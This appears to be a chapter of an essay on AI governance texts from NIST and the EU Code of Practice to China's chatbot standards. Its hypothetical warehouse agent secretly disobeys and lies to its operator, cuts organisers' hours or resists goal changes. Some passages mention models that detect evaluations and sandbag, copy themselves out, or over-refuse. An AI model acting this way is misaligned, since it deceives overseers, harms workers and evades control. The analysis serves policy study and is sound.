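| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and a tolerance for risk | Names a manager who answers for unfair rankings |
| Map | Describes the use, the setting and the people the system could affect | Notes that rejected applicants never see the tool |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | Compares rankings of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex |
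| Manage | Decides which risks to treat first, and treats them | Prepares to switch the tool off if it strays from its intended use |

NIST also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Validity and reliability are the base for the rest, since a hiring assistant that cannot tell good applicants from bad ones is of little use even if it is transparent.

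Most guidelines before 2023 offered little help when such demands conflict. NIST discusses these conflicts openly. It notes, for example, that privacy techniques can make a system less accurate when data are sparse, which in turn affects fairness. Suppose that 12 of the 300 applicants are disabled and the assistant puts forward two of them. If the company blurs its counts by up to three in either direction so that nobody can identify an individual, the recorded figure could be anything from zero to five, or 0% to 42% of the disabled applicants, and the company can no longer tell whether it discriminates against them.

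NIST advises that the right balance between the seven characteristics depends on the values at stake in the particular setting, and that organisations should decide it openly and be able to justify the result. People have to choose the measures and thresholds because the framework does not prescribe them. Human values are not one of the seven characteristics and are considered only when the characteristics conflict. This seems to describe accurately how engineers encounter values, but it leaves the organisation to decide which values, and whose, to apply.

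In July 2024 NIST added a generative AI profile to its risk management framework, listing twelve risks. Several concern what models do, such as confidently stating falsehoods, which NIST calls confabulation, or producing hateful or dangerous material. NIST warns that tests before release may not match real use, and recommends adversarial testing and field trials. The profile makes the framework address model behaviour more directly, but sets no threshold that a model must meet.

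Another of the twelve risks, "human-AI configuration", covers people who trust a system too much or become attached to it. NIST's April 2024 draft definition also included misspecified goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems, but the final definition omits both.

### The World Economic Forum's auditable steps

The World Economic Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024) states the approach behind all these documents most explicitly. The Forum published this white paper through a council co-chaired by Virginia Dignum, who had opposed the passage on long-term risks in the EU's guidelines. The paper defines value alignment as making AI systems behave consistently with human values, and requires that every step from values to norms to checks be "explicit and auditable". Three examples show how this would work.

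| | Healthcare | Credit scoring | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Patient autonomy | Fairness | Safety |
| Norm | Respect patients' choices of treatment | Do not discriminate | Prevent accidents |
| Requirement | Tools that take in the patient's wishes and, where customary, the family's | Varied training data, audits for bias | Rigorous testing, monitoring, backup systems |
| Check | Survey patients' satisfaction and how well the tool supports local customs | Keep analysing the audits and the gap between groups | Track how much of the time the system is running, and review accidents |

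The rows correspond closely to the steps from value to requirement that the IEEE's committee and Spiekermann set out, and they make the weak points easy to see. Patients may be satisfied with a system that steers them towards the cheaper treatment, so a survey is poor evidence of autonomy. A car's software can run without interruption while the car drives badly. An auditor could confirm that such a company had documented every step and carried out every check even if the checks measured the wrong thing.

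For credit scoring, the Forum recommends the ratio used in the four-fifths rule. It says that deciding how much bias is acceptable needs "societal agreement", but doesn't describe how to reach it.

The Forum is also vague about conflicts between sources of values. It lists the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, moral philosophy, national laws, social norms and users' preferences. It says that social norms apply only if they are consistent with both the law and universal values, but not which of those two takes priority. One of its examples is Thailand's law against insulting the monarch, which AI systems there have to obey. If a Thai student asks a chatbot to help write an essay against that law, the chatbot may have to choose between Thai law and the freedom of expression in the Universal Declaration. An auditable process would at best record which one the chatbot's maker chose.

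### The first harmonised standard

In the EU, a harmonised standard has more legal force than any of these because following it gives a presumption of conformity with the law. The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, and their joint committee, JTC 21, has been drafting them.

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European standards committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose, because the European Commission judged that it has a different concept of risk and a different overall objective. ISO's management standards define risk roughly as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under the ISO definition, a hiring assistant that marks down women is a risk because its maker may lose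 customers or a lawsuit, whereas under the Act it is a risk because women lose jobs, even if nobody finds out. The impact assessments in ISO/IEC 42001 narrow this gap but do not change the management system's purpose.

In a webinar, the British standards body BSI (2026) explained that JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, whose structure follows Article 17. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

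A provider that follows EN 18286 gets the presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but not for the accuracy of its assistant or for whether a recruiter can effectively overrule it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect in claiming that it "changes everything". Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 concerns the organisation, but it ties the organisation's procedures to a law that exists to protect other people.

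The rest of the series, on subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging, is late. In October 2025 the two bodies took exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). These included having a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

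### Why rights are hard to standardise

European product standards have traditionally protected health and safety. A committee can agree on how narrow the gap in a machine's guard must be to keep fingers out, because finger sizes vary little and everyone wants to prevent injuries. Ho-Dac (2023) points out in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Act was the first law of its type to add the protection of fundamental rights. Ho-Dac, a law professor who also sits on the French standards committee for AI, argues that the main danger of some AI systems is that they infringe people's rights, so a standard for reducing that danger has to consider rights. Some others involved think rights are a matter for the EU's constitutional order and don't belong in a technical standard.

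That seems right, but it does not tell a committee what to write. Under the checklist that the European Commission uses to review draft standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and it should avoid interpreting legal requirements. If JTC 21 wrote that women must go forward at least four-fifths as often as men, any tester could reproduce the result, but the committee would have decided what discrimination law means. If it required only an "appropriate" measure of fairness, it would avoid interpreting the law, but each company could choose between equal shares and equal chances. It is hard to think of a wording that would satisfy the whole checklist.

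*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) predicts that even the European standard on accuracy, which sounds like a purely technical matter, will probably describe a procedure and leave the important choices to providers, and in the end to the authorities that enforce the Act, because European standards usually avoid hard questions of value. For the hiring assistant, one such choice is whether it is worse to reject a good applicant or to interview a bad one.

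Committees also have to stay within the Act. *It's complicated* (2025) gives the example that if the Act required discrimination tests only for a system's input data, a standard could not necessarily require them for its outputs. A provider could then balance its training data carefully and still sell an assistant that marks people down for career breaks. The paper warns that fairness standards can give people a false sense of safety.

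### Who gave the committees a mandate?

Many critics object to leaving these decisions to standards bodies at all. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grants that the AI Act has stronger democratic backing than any other AI regulation, since an elected parliament passed it. Private organisations that lack this backing then translate fairness, transparency and human oversight into technical specifications.

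In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory took a version of this objection to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and that the public had a right to know who the experts worked for and what they discussed. The EU's highest court had already ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Yet the European Commission conceded that the committee's online platform shows its officials only which national body appointed an expert, and that it has no official statistics on how many experts represent industry.

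The Commission mainly replies that it controls the process even though it doesn't draft the standards. It writes the request, seven of its officials observe the committee, and it reviews each standard before listing it. Parliament and national governments can formally object afterwards. The Commission adds that drafting requires industry's expertise, and that in a 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But the number of experts is weak evidence of influence. The European Trade Union Confederation, which leads the committee's group on inclusiveness, receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for its standards work in all fields, an amount a large technology company can spend on a few engineers.

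Standards are voluntary under the EU AI Act, so a provider may show compliance in other ways. But *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that without standards, every provider would have to invent its own proof, and assessors would have to judge evidence they could hardly compare. For hiring tools, the assessor is usually the provider itself, because the Act requires an outside body only for biometric identification, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes.

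This second reply is partly persuasive. When a committee declines to choose a measure of fairness, the maker of the hiring assistant has to choose one, also without a mandate and with no trade unionists taking part. But the reply does not justify secrecy, because a committee could publish its minutes and its members' employers and still write the same standards.

The European Ombudsman came to a similar view on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review of standards is meaningful, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. She ruled on the Commission's conduct, not on who should define fairness. The AI Act provides one way for a public institution to define it, because Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications"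 where standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards did not satisfy the Act.

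## Alignment with human intent enters government texts, 2023 to 2026

The standards committees worked mostly on tools with a known purpose, such as hiring. In 2023 governments turned to general-purpose models, which can do many things nobody specifically planned, and used a phrase from alignment research, "alignment with human intent", to describe their concern.

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) at a summit the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. For AI already used in housing, jobs and health care, the governments wanted to address human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, much as the OECD and UNESCO had. For "frontier" models, those at least as capable as the best of the day, they saw substantial risks from intentional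 misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

The declaration therefore mostly discusses values when it covers everyday AI, and intent when it covers the most powerful models. It doesn't specify whose intent it means. A model's developer, a company that builds a product on it and a user may all want different things. The governments also partly attribute the control problems to capabilities that people do not fully understand and cannot easily predict. This explanation is incomplete, because a developer could measure exactly what a model can do without learning what it tends to do.

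EU negotiators settled the main points of the AI Act the following month. The Act's recital 110 repeats the Bletchley phrase word for word and attributes it to "international approaches" (European Commission, *Recital 110*). It also adds risks that the declaration does not name, such as models that copy themselves or train other models. It lists harmful bias alongside loss of control, which brings values back into the discussion of powerful models, though only as harms to people. Lawmakers did not yet describe a model itself as having good or bad values.

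The declaration and the recital create no duties, but Article 55 of the Act requires the makers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks (large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities), report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

### A harmful order

Intent and values often coincide, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose the personnel director of a warehouse company uses an AI agent that can read staff emails and change the rota. She tells it to find out who is organising a union and to write grounds for dismissing them. Dismissing people for organising a union is illegal across the EU. The first three rows below show what the agent might do with her order. In the last row, her order is harmless.

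| What the agent does | Does it fit her intent? | Does it fit human values? |
|---|---|---|
| **Obeys.** It names six people and invents poor performance reviews for them | Yes | No |
| **Refuses openly.** It tells her that it won't help, and why | No, though its developer may have intended this | Yes |
| **Disobeys in secret.** It reports that it found nobody, and warns the six | No | People will disagree |
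| **Takes a harmful shortcut.** Told only to reduce disruption, it works out who the organisers are and cuts their hours | Presumably not | No |

The obedient agent is perfectly intent-aligned in Christiano's sense. Under the Bletchley Declaration, its conduct would count as misuse, which places the fault with the director. That is fair to the developer but gives the six workers little protection. In the past, the director would have needed a clerk to read the emails, and the clerk might have refused or talked to a lawyer. An agent that always does what she means removes that obstacle, and better intent alignment removes it more reliably.

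The agent that warns the workers lied to the director in charge of it. Some readers will approve, but neither she nor the agent's developer can easily tell an agent that lies for good reasons from one that lies for bad ones. Open refusal avoids this problem because the director can still switch the agent off or replace it. The harmful shortcut is the case alignment researchers usually have in mind, and the phrase in recital 110 fits it best.

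### Ten propensities in the EU's Code of Practice

The most detailed official treatment of these failures is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which shows companies how they can comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would cover only five to fifteen companies.

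Appendix 1 of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* separates a model's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or what it tends to do. The chapter lists ten propensities.

| Propensity in the Code | What it might look like in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent | Told to reduce disruption, the agent cuts the organisers' hours |
| Misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights | It writes the grounds for dismissal because the director asked |
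| Using its capabilities harmfully, for instance to manipulate or deceive | It tells a worker that everyone else has left the union |
| "Hallucinating", or obscuring its sources | It cites an email that nobody sent |
| Discriminatory bias | It suspects workers with foreign names first |
| Unreliable performance | It names different people each time she asks |
| Lawlessness | It opens private messages that a human investigator could not lawfully read |
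| Harmful resistance to a change of goal, or power-seeking | It carries on after she cancels the task |
| Colluding with other AI systems | It gets the payroll agent to hide the cut in hours |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | The two agents keep undoing each other's changes |

The Code lists intent and values separately, so a company cannot answer a question about one with evidence about the other. In 2016 the IEEE used two chapters, one of them on general AI, to cover similar material. The Code also treats values as something a model can lack, whereas recital 110 mentions only the resulting harm.

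The entry on lawlessness is probably the most original. It covers acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that "similarly situated persons" would have. Nobody can sue the agent, but testers can ask what the law would require of a human assistant given the director's order, and often find an answer. This makes the vague word "values" more definite, at least where the law is decent.

The Code does not rank the ten. If intent and values conflict, as they do over the director's order, the company decides which takes priority. But the company must tell the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, which principles it intends the model to follow and how the model should prioritise different principles and instructions. A regulator could therefore find out that a company had put customers' orders above workers' rights, which was not possible under the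 earlier guidelines.

The ten items on the list are only possible sources of systemic risk, and a model may have any of them as long as its maker judges the resulting risk acceptable. One employer's campaign against a union is not a systemic risk. If thousands of employers did the same, the risk to fundamental rights might qualify, but the model's maker would have to identify it without being prompted by the Code's list of mandatory risks. The four risks that every maker must assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Misalignment with values can count towards loss of control, but the obedient agent remains under control. The Code therefore names this failure clearly but does not guarantee that anyone will assess it.

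### From a test to a report

Resistance to a change of goal gets fuller treatment, because it leads directly to loss of control. For the company that makes the model inside the warehouse agent, the process might go like this:

1. **Identify the risk.** Loss of control is compulsory. The Code defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The company also writes scenarios, for instance that agents in thousands of warehouses keep pursuing an old staffing target after their operators have changed it.
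2. **Test the model.** Testers change the agent's goal in the middle of a task, say 3,000 times, and count how often it continues with the old one. They must use state-of-the-art methods, do some open-ended testing, and take precautions against a model that notices the test and behaves well for the occasion. Outside evaluators must test it too, unless the company has searched and found nobody qualified, or the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed.
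3. **Estimate the risk.** The company combines the results with its scenarios and with information from elsewhere, such as past incidents. A number is optional, and a rating such as "moderate" will do.
4. **Decide.** The company compares the model with risk levels that it has defined in advance, and leaves a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, it must withhold or restrict the model, or add safeguards and assess it again.
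5. **Report.** By the time the model goes on the market, the AI Office receives a report that justifies the decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would fail. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples from each test. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter version first and the rest up to 15 working days later.
6. **Keep watching.** The company monitors the model in use and normally updates the report on its most capable models every six months. If it learns that a model has caused a serious security breach, for example by copying itself out of secure storage, it has five days to report this.

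This is far more specific than anything in the guidelines of 2019, but no rule can ensure that the testing in step 2 detects rare failures. Suppose that the agent accepts the new goal in all 3,000 trials. If it resists with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no resistance in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate of resistance is below about 0.1%. If operators around the world change an agent's goal a million times a day, there could still be up to about 1,000 failures a day.

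The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If it can recognise a test, another 30,000 trials will not help. The drafters knew this, since their definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming. But they could only ask companies to use the best available methods to counter it.

Perhaps for this reason, the risk levels in step 4 must refer to capabilities, while propensities are optional. A company can set its limit at whether the model *could* evade its operators, and need not include whether it tends to. This is practical because testers who see a model break out of a secure environment once know that it can, but no number of tests without an escape proves that it never will. A model too weak to escape is also safe whatever its tendencies. The approach stops working once models are capable enough to evade control,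 because the company then has to rely on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour.

CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, considered the chapter far more rigorous than companies' existing practice but identified two weaknesses. First, companies decide themselves how much risk is acceptable, although defining the levels beforehand makes it harder to relax them just before a launch. Second, companies need to publish summaries of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so outsiders will see little of the evidence. A company may also revise its risk levels if it records the change and explains it to the AI Office.

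### Who signed, and what enforcement has shown

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 28 signatories in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had refused to sign, and none of the large Chinese developers was on the list. The total overstates the reach of the safety chapter, because many signatories are small firms that almost certainly do not train models large enough to fall under it.

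A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way. Signing reduces paperwork and gives more legal certainty. Under the Act, only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, although CSET uses that term for the benefit of signing. A signatory can still break the law by failing to do what it promised.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months later, there is no sign of a public fine or of a decision on how much misalignment is too much. Officials may still have acted, since four months is a short time for such an investigation and much of the contact between companies and the AI Office is confidential.

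The experts who drafted the safety chapter worried about this stage in advance. In a statement published with the Code, they called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and for reviews about every two years. They also warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. A regulator needs staff who can judge the quality of tests when it receives results for a dozen models, each with its own methods and definition of acceptable risk.

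### Research programmes, and whose values

Other governments adopted the vocabulary mainly to describe a subject for research. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, published in May 2024, lists safety and alignment research as one of nine areas for action. Under the framework, models should align with both human intention and human values. It distinguishes research on training better-aligned models from research on checking models after training. The framework is voluntary, and its section on alignment mostly recommends more research and international cooperation.

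The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities followed in May 2025, after a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China. It divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. The second part separates *validation*, which checks whether the developer has specified the right behaviour, from *verification*, which checks whether the system behaves as specified. If the warehouse agent is specified to carry out every instruction from management, it passes verification by obeying. Only validation would reveal the problem, and that requires someone to consult the warehouse workers or at least consider them.

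The participants also argued that competitors could share some safety research, such as ways of verifying a system, because it gives nobody much commercial advantage. That may explain why Chinese and American researchers could agree on the list. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published four months later, also covers loss of control.

In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched the Alignment Project to fund alignment research, with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and supported some 60 projects. It invites proposals from fields such as game theory, computational complexity and cognitive science as well as machine learning. Cognitive science is relevant because people supervise the models, and a supervisor who is tired or easily flattered may approve the wrong behaviour.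 The fund is small compared with what companies spend on making models more capable, but most AI ethics guidelines came with no research money.

None of these programmes settles whose intentions or values count. The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. It treats alignment as a relation to human intentions or values, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. In the warehouse, the developer may want the agent to refuse, the director wants it to obey, and the workers would like a warning. Each could correctly call a different agent aligned. The report reviews evidence and does not recommend policies, so it leaves the choice to governments, which have mostly written "human intent" without specifying whose.

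### The Manchester Compact

In late 2026 the British government made control its main demand. On 29 November the AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), told the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that there were "no known methods" of ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as adding that no reliable evidence suggests current techniques can make more capable systems safe. The directors were "highly uncertain" whether capabilities would advance faster than people's ability to control them, but thought this could happen on the current course.

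The next day Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree with other governments when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
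- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and developers keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

The original wording of the first guardrail, "AI does what we want", restates the Bletchley phrase in plain English and has the same gap. Burnham said that elected governments serving the public should shape AI's future, so "we" presumably means citizens. But the G20 includes governments that nobody elected. If a security ministry tells an agent to list everyone who has criticised the king, and the agent does so accurately, it has done what that government wants. The fourth guardrail might exclude this use, but no government will sign a text that classes its own police as bad actors.

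The third guardrail is easier to test. According to a transcript by the MP Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister suggested to the committee that independent experts might work inside the companies. Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Companies have legitimate secrets, and some details would help attackers, but an independent check is much less useful if the company being examined decides what the public may read.

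The compact is only a proposal. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a domestic AI law, so for now British developers have no new duties under either.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Four days later, on 4 December 2026, the Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, published ten principles that had grown out of a meeting between King Charles III and AI leaders in September. The New Statesman's *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), an article in a Ghanaian newspaper, lists their headings, which come to roughly this:

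1. Human progress depends on AI.
2. Anyone working on the most advanced AI should be cautious.
3. AI has to benefit people and nature.
4. Those with power over AI are responsible for how they use it, and should have to answer to somebody.
5. For the gravest decisions, a human being must be accountable.
6. All of this covers robots and other machines as well as software.
7. Developers should design AI to be safe, honest and transparent.
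8. Everyone should get a fair share of the gains and bear a fair share of the costs.
9. AI should give more people satisfying work.
10. AI should improve education, especially for young and disadvantaged people.

None of the principles' headings contains the word "alignment". Most of the principles concern what people should do with AI, and the seventh is the main exception. Like the British rules for robots of 2010, the principles place responsibility on people. The king made the same point at the launch, saying "the decisions will remain ours; the consequences will remain ours", according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

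It is not clear what the companies have committed to. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signatories, but adds that nobody yet knows whether the principles bind them. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) more cautiously describes such companies as participants who contributed. It says the principles are meant to offer values and limits for judging choices, without prescribing a system of regulation.

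Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, responded that companies cannot keep acting as if they decide what happens, and that governments should listen to the developers' own warnings. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values. The two positions are compatible in principle, but a company loses nothing by discussing values, whereas a regulator could stop it from releasing a model.

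The four main texts cover the failures in the warehouse unevenly:

| Text | The agent obeys a harmful order | It disobeys in secret | It takes a harmful shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration and recital 110 | As misuse by the director | As a problem of control | As a problem of control |
| Code of Practice | As misalignment with values, and lawlessness | As deception, and misalignment with intent | As misalignment with intent and values |
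| Manchester Compact | Only as AI in the hands of a bad actor | Under the first guardrail | Under the first guardrail |
| Dumfries House Principles | Through the director's accountability, and the duty to serve people | Under honesty | Under safety |

### Demanding what nobody can certify

One objection to all these texts is that they name a technical problem without giving a way to show that anyone has solved it. If de Zoete and Burnikell are right, no developer can currently guarantee the first guardrail of the Manchester Compact. Großmann's argument about the limits of certification supports a similar conclusion. Governments may then reassure the public with a promise that engineers cannot keep, and companies may learn to produce documents that only look like proof.

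Defenders can answer that the better texts do not demand proof. The Code requires a company to justify why a risk is acceptable, and a company can do that for an imperfectly aligned model by limiting what the model can access. The warehouse agent cannot dismiss anyone without access to the personnel system. The first guardrail also includes noticing problems and intervening, which people can do without having solved alignment. This answer is good for today's warehouse agents but weaker for the systems that worried the two directors, who doubted that current techniques, including such restrictions, would be enough for more capable models.

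Another reply is that officials have to name a problem before they can fund research on it or require companies to report it. The Alignment Project gives this some support, as does the Code, since a company that must report how its model responds to a change of goal has to test that first. After a few years, the AI Office should have results from many models and know much better than anyone does now which tests predict trouble. The Ditchley Foundation quotes John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, who says engineers are responsible for putting the principles into practice, including by testing systems and being able to intervene when things go wrong.

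A requirement that nobody can meet can also be useful if failing it has a consequence. Regulators refuse to approve an unsafe drug even if its maker has tried hard and nobody knows how to make it safer. The Code similarly directs a company not to proceed with a model whose risk is unacceptable, although the company judges the risk itself. The Manchester Compact and the Dumfries House Principles do not yet specify what should happen to a model that fails.

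## China's norms, from principles of harmony to tests of what models say, 2019 to 2026

A company usually has to file a chatbot with the authorities and submit a safety assessment before offering it to the Chinese public. The assessment covers what the chatbot says and how often it refuses to answer. China's first AI principles were far less specific and had much in common with the OECD's.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, published the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019 with several universities and technology companies. The fifteen principles include respect for privacy, dignity, freedom and rights. One is that AI research should conform to human values. Another calls for continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The EU's expert group had cut its discussion of that subject to a short paragraph and a footnote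 in April 2019.

In June 2019 a national committee of experts issued eight governance principles. Fairness, inclusiveness, privacy, safety and responsibility are familiar from the OECD's list. The less familiar first principle, "harmony and friendliness", is that AI should conform to human values and promote harmony between people and machines.

Unlike a right, which a worker can invoke against an employer or the state, harmony describes how well a whole community gets on. The director of the warehouse company could say that using an agent to quietly identify union organisers keeps the workplace harmonious. The organisers could answer that a workplace where software reads everyone's emails is not harmonious, but the principle gives them no legal claim.

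The same committee published its Ethical Norms in September 2021. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* shows that they address managing, researching, supplying and using AI. The six basic norms cover human welfare, fairness, privacy and security, controllability, accountability and ethical education. The norm on controllability is the most concrete, since it specifies that people should be able to decline a service that uses AI, withdraw from it at any time and shut the system down. The OECD did not add a clause on overriding AI systems until 2024.

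Like the British rules for robots, the norms place most duties on people. They give no way to tell whether anyone has met these duties, and the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW*, an introduction to the translation, notes that the norms do not specify how they will be enforced.

### From twelve values to a list of prohibitions

The government's approach changed after ChatGPT appeared. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI. Providers must uphold the "core socialist values" and must not generate banned content, such as incitement to subvert state power. The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a hiring assistant that a company builds only for its own recruiters.

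The Communist Party lists twelve core socialist values: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. These are of little use to a tester, because a chatbot that tells a pupil to question her teacher might be promoting freedom or undermining harmony.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, turned the measures into requirements that companies could check. Under its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), providers are to assess their service and submit the report when they file the service. A national standard, GB/T 45654, took over in November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it is formally voluntary, but it supports the filing process for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. A company that ignored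 it would have to satisfy the regulator another way.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the current text, lists 31 risks in five groups. Under it, a company should write a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against the core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, ethnic hatred, pornography | 50 |
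| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, useless answers | 20 |

The first group is named after the core values, but it lists only things a chatbot must not produce, so it does not test whether the chatbot promotes democracy or freedom. Equality gets more coverage, because the second group deals with discrimination in some detail. Most of the twelve values are lost in the step from value to requirement, which the IEEE's committee and Spiekermann described.

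Many of the prohibitions are older than chatbots. The 2024 text takes its idea of "illegal and unhealthy information" from existing rules on online content, which list 11 illegal and 9 unhealthy types. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* compared a draft of the requirements with those rules and found that the prohibitions generally matched. The standard therefore largely extends to AI systems what the state already required of websites, rather than starting from the question of what values an AI system should have.

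### The thresholds

The company, or an outside evaluator, draws random samples and compares the results with these limits:

| What they check | Sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | At least 4,000 items by hand, and a tenth of the data by software | At least 96% and 98% free of illegal and unhealthy information |
| Answers to the main question bank | At least 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
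| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The body of the standard requires the 90% pass rate. The two refusal limits have a weaker status because they are in an appendix of reference methods. The body also requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others, which is stricter than the appendix's limits but vaguer.

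Without the requirement in the last row of the table, a model could do very well by refusing almost everything, since a refusal contains hardly any of the 31 risks. The bank of harmless questions has to cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other topics, so a company can't pass by blocking every question that mentions the Party.

### Passing both refusal tests

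Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to launch a homework helper. Pupils will ask about Qiu Shaoyun, a Korean War soldier who, according to the official history, burned to death without moving so as not to reveal his unit's position. The helper should explain how he died but refuse to write a joke about it. A list of forbidden words can't distinguish the two requests because both contain his name.

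The company's software gives each question a risk score from 0 to 100, and the helper refuses everything above a cut-off. To pass, it must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and at most 15 of the 300 harmless ones. The company tries three cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Forbidden questions refused | Harmless questions refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 270 (90%) | 6 (2%) | Refuses too few forbidden questions |
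| 60 | 282 (94%) | 18 (6%) | Fails both tests |
| 50 | 291 (97%) | 36 (12%) | Refuses too many harmless questions |

Lowering the cut-off catches more forbidden questions but also more harmless ones, and here no setting satisfies both limits. The company needs software that separates the two kinds of question better. If the scores in each bank follow a bell curve of the same width, the cut-off must be at least 1.64 standard deviations below the average score for forbidden questions and at least 1.64 above the average for harmless ones, so the two averages must be at least about 3.3 standard deviations apart. Software that meets this condition might pass by refusing 288 of the forbidden questions and 12 of the harmless ones.

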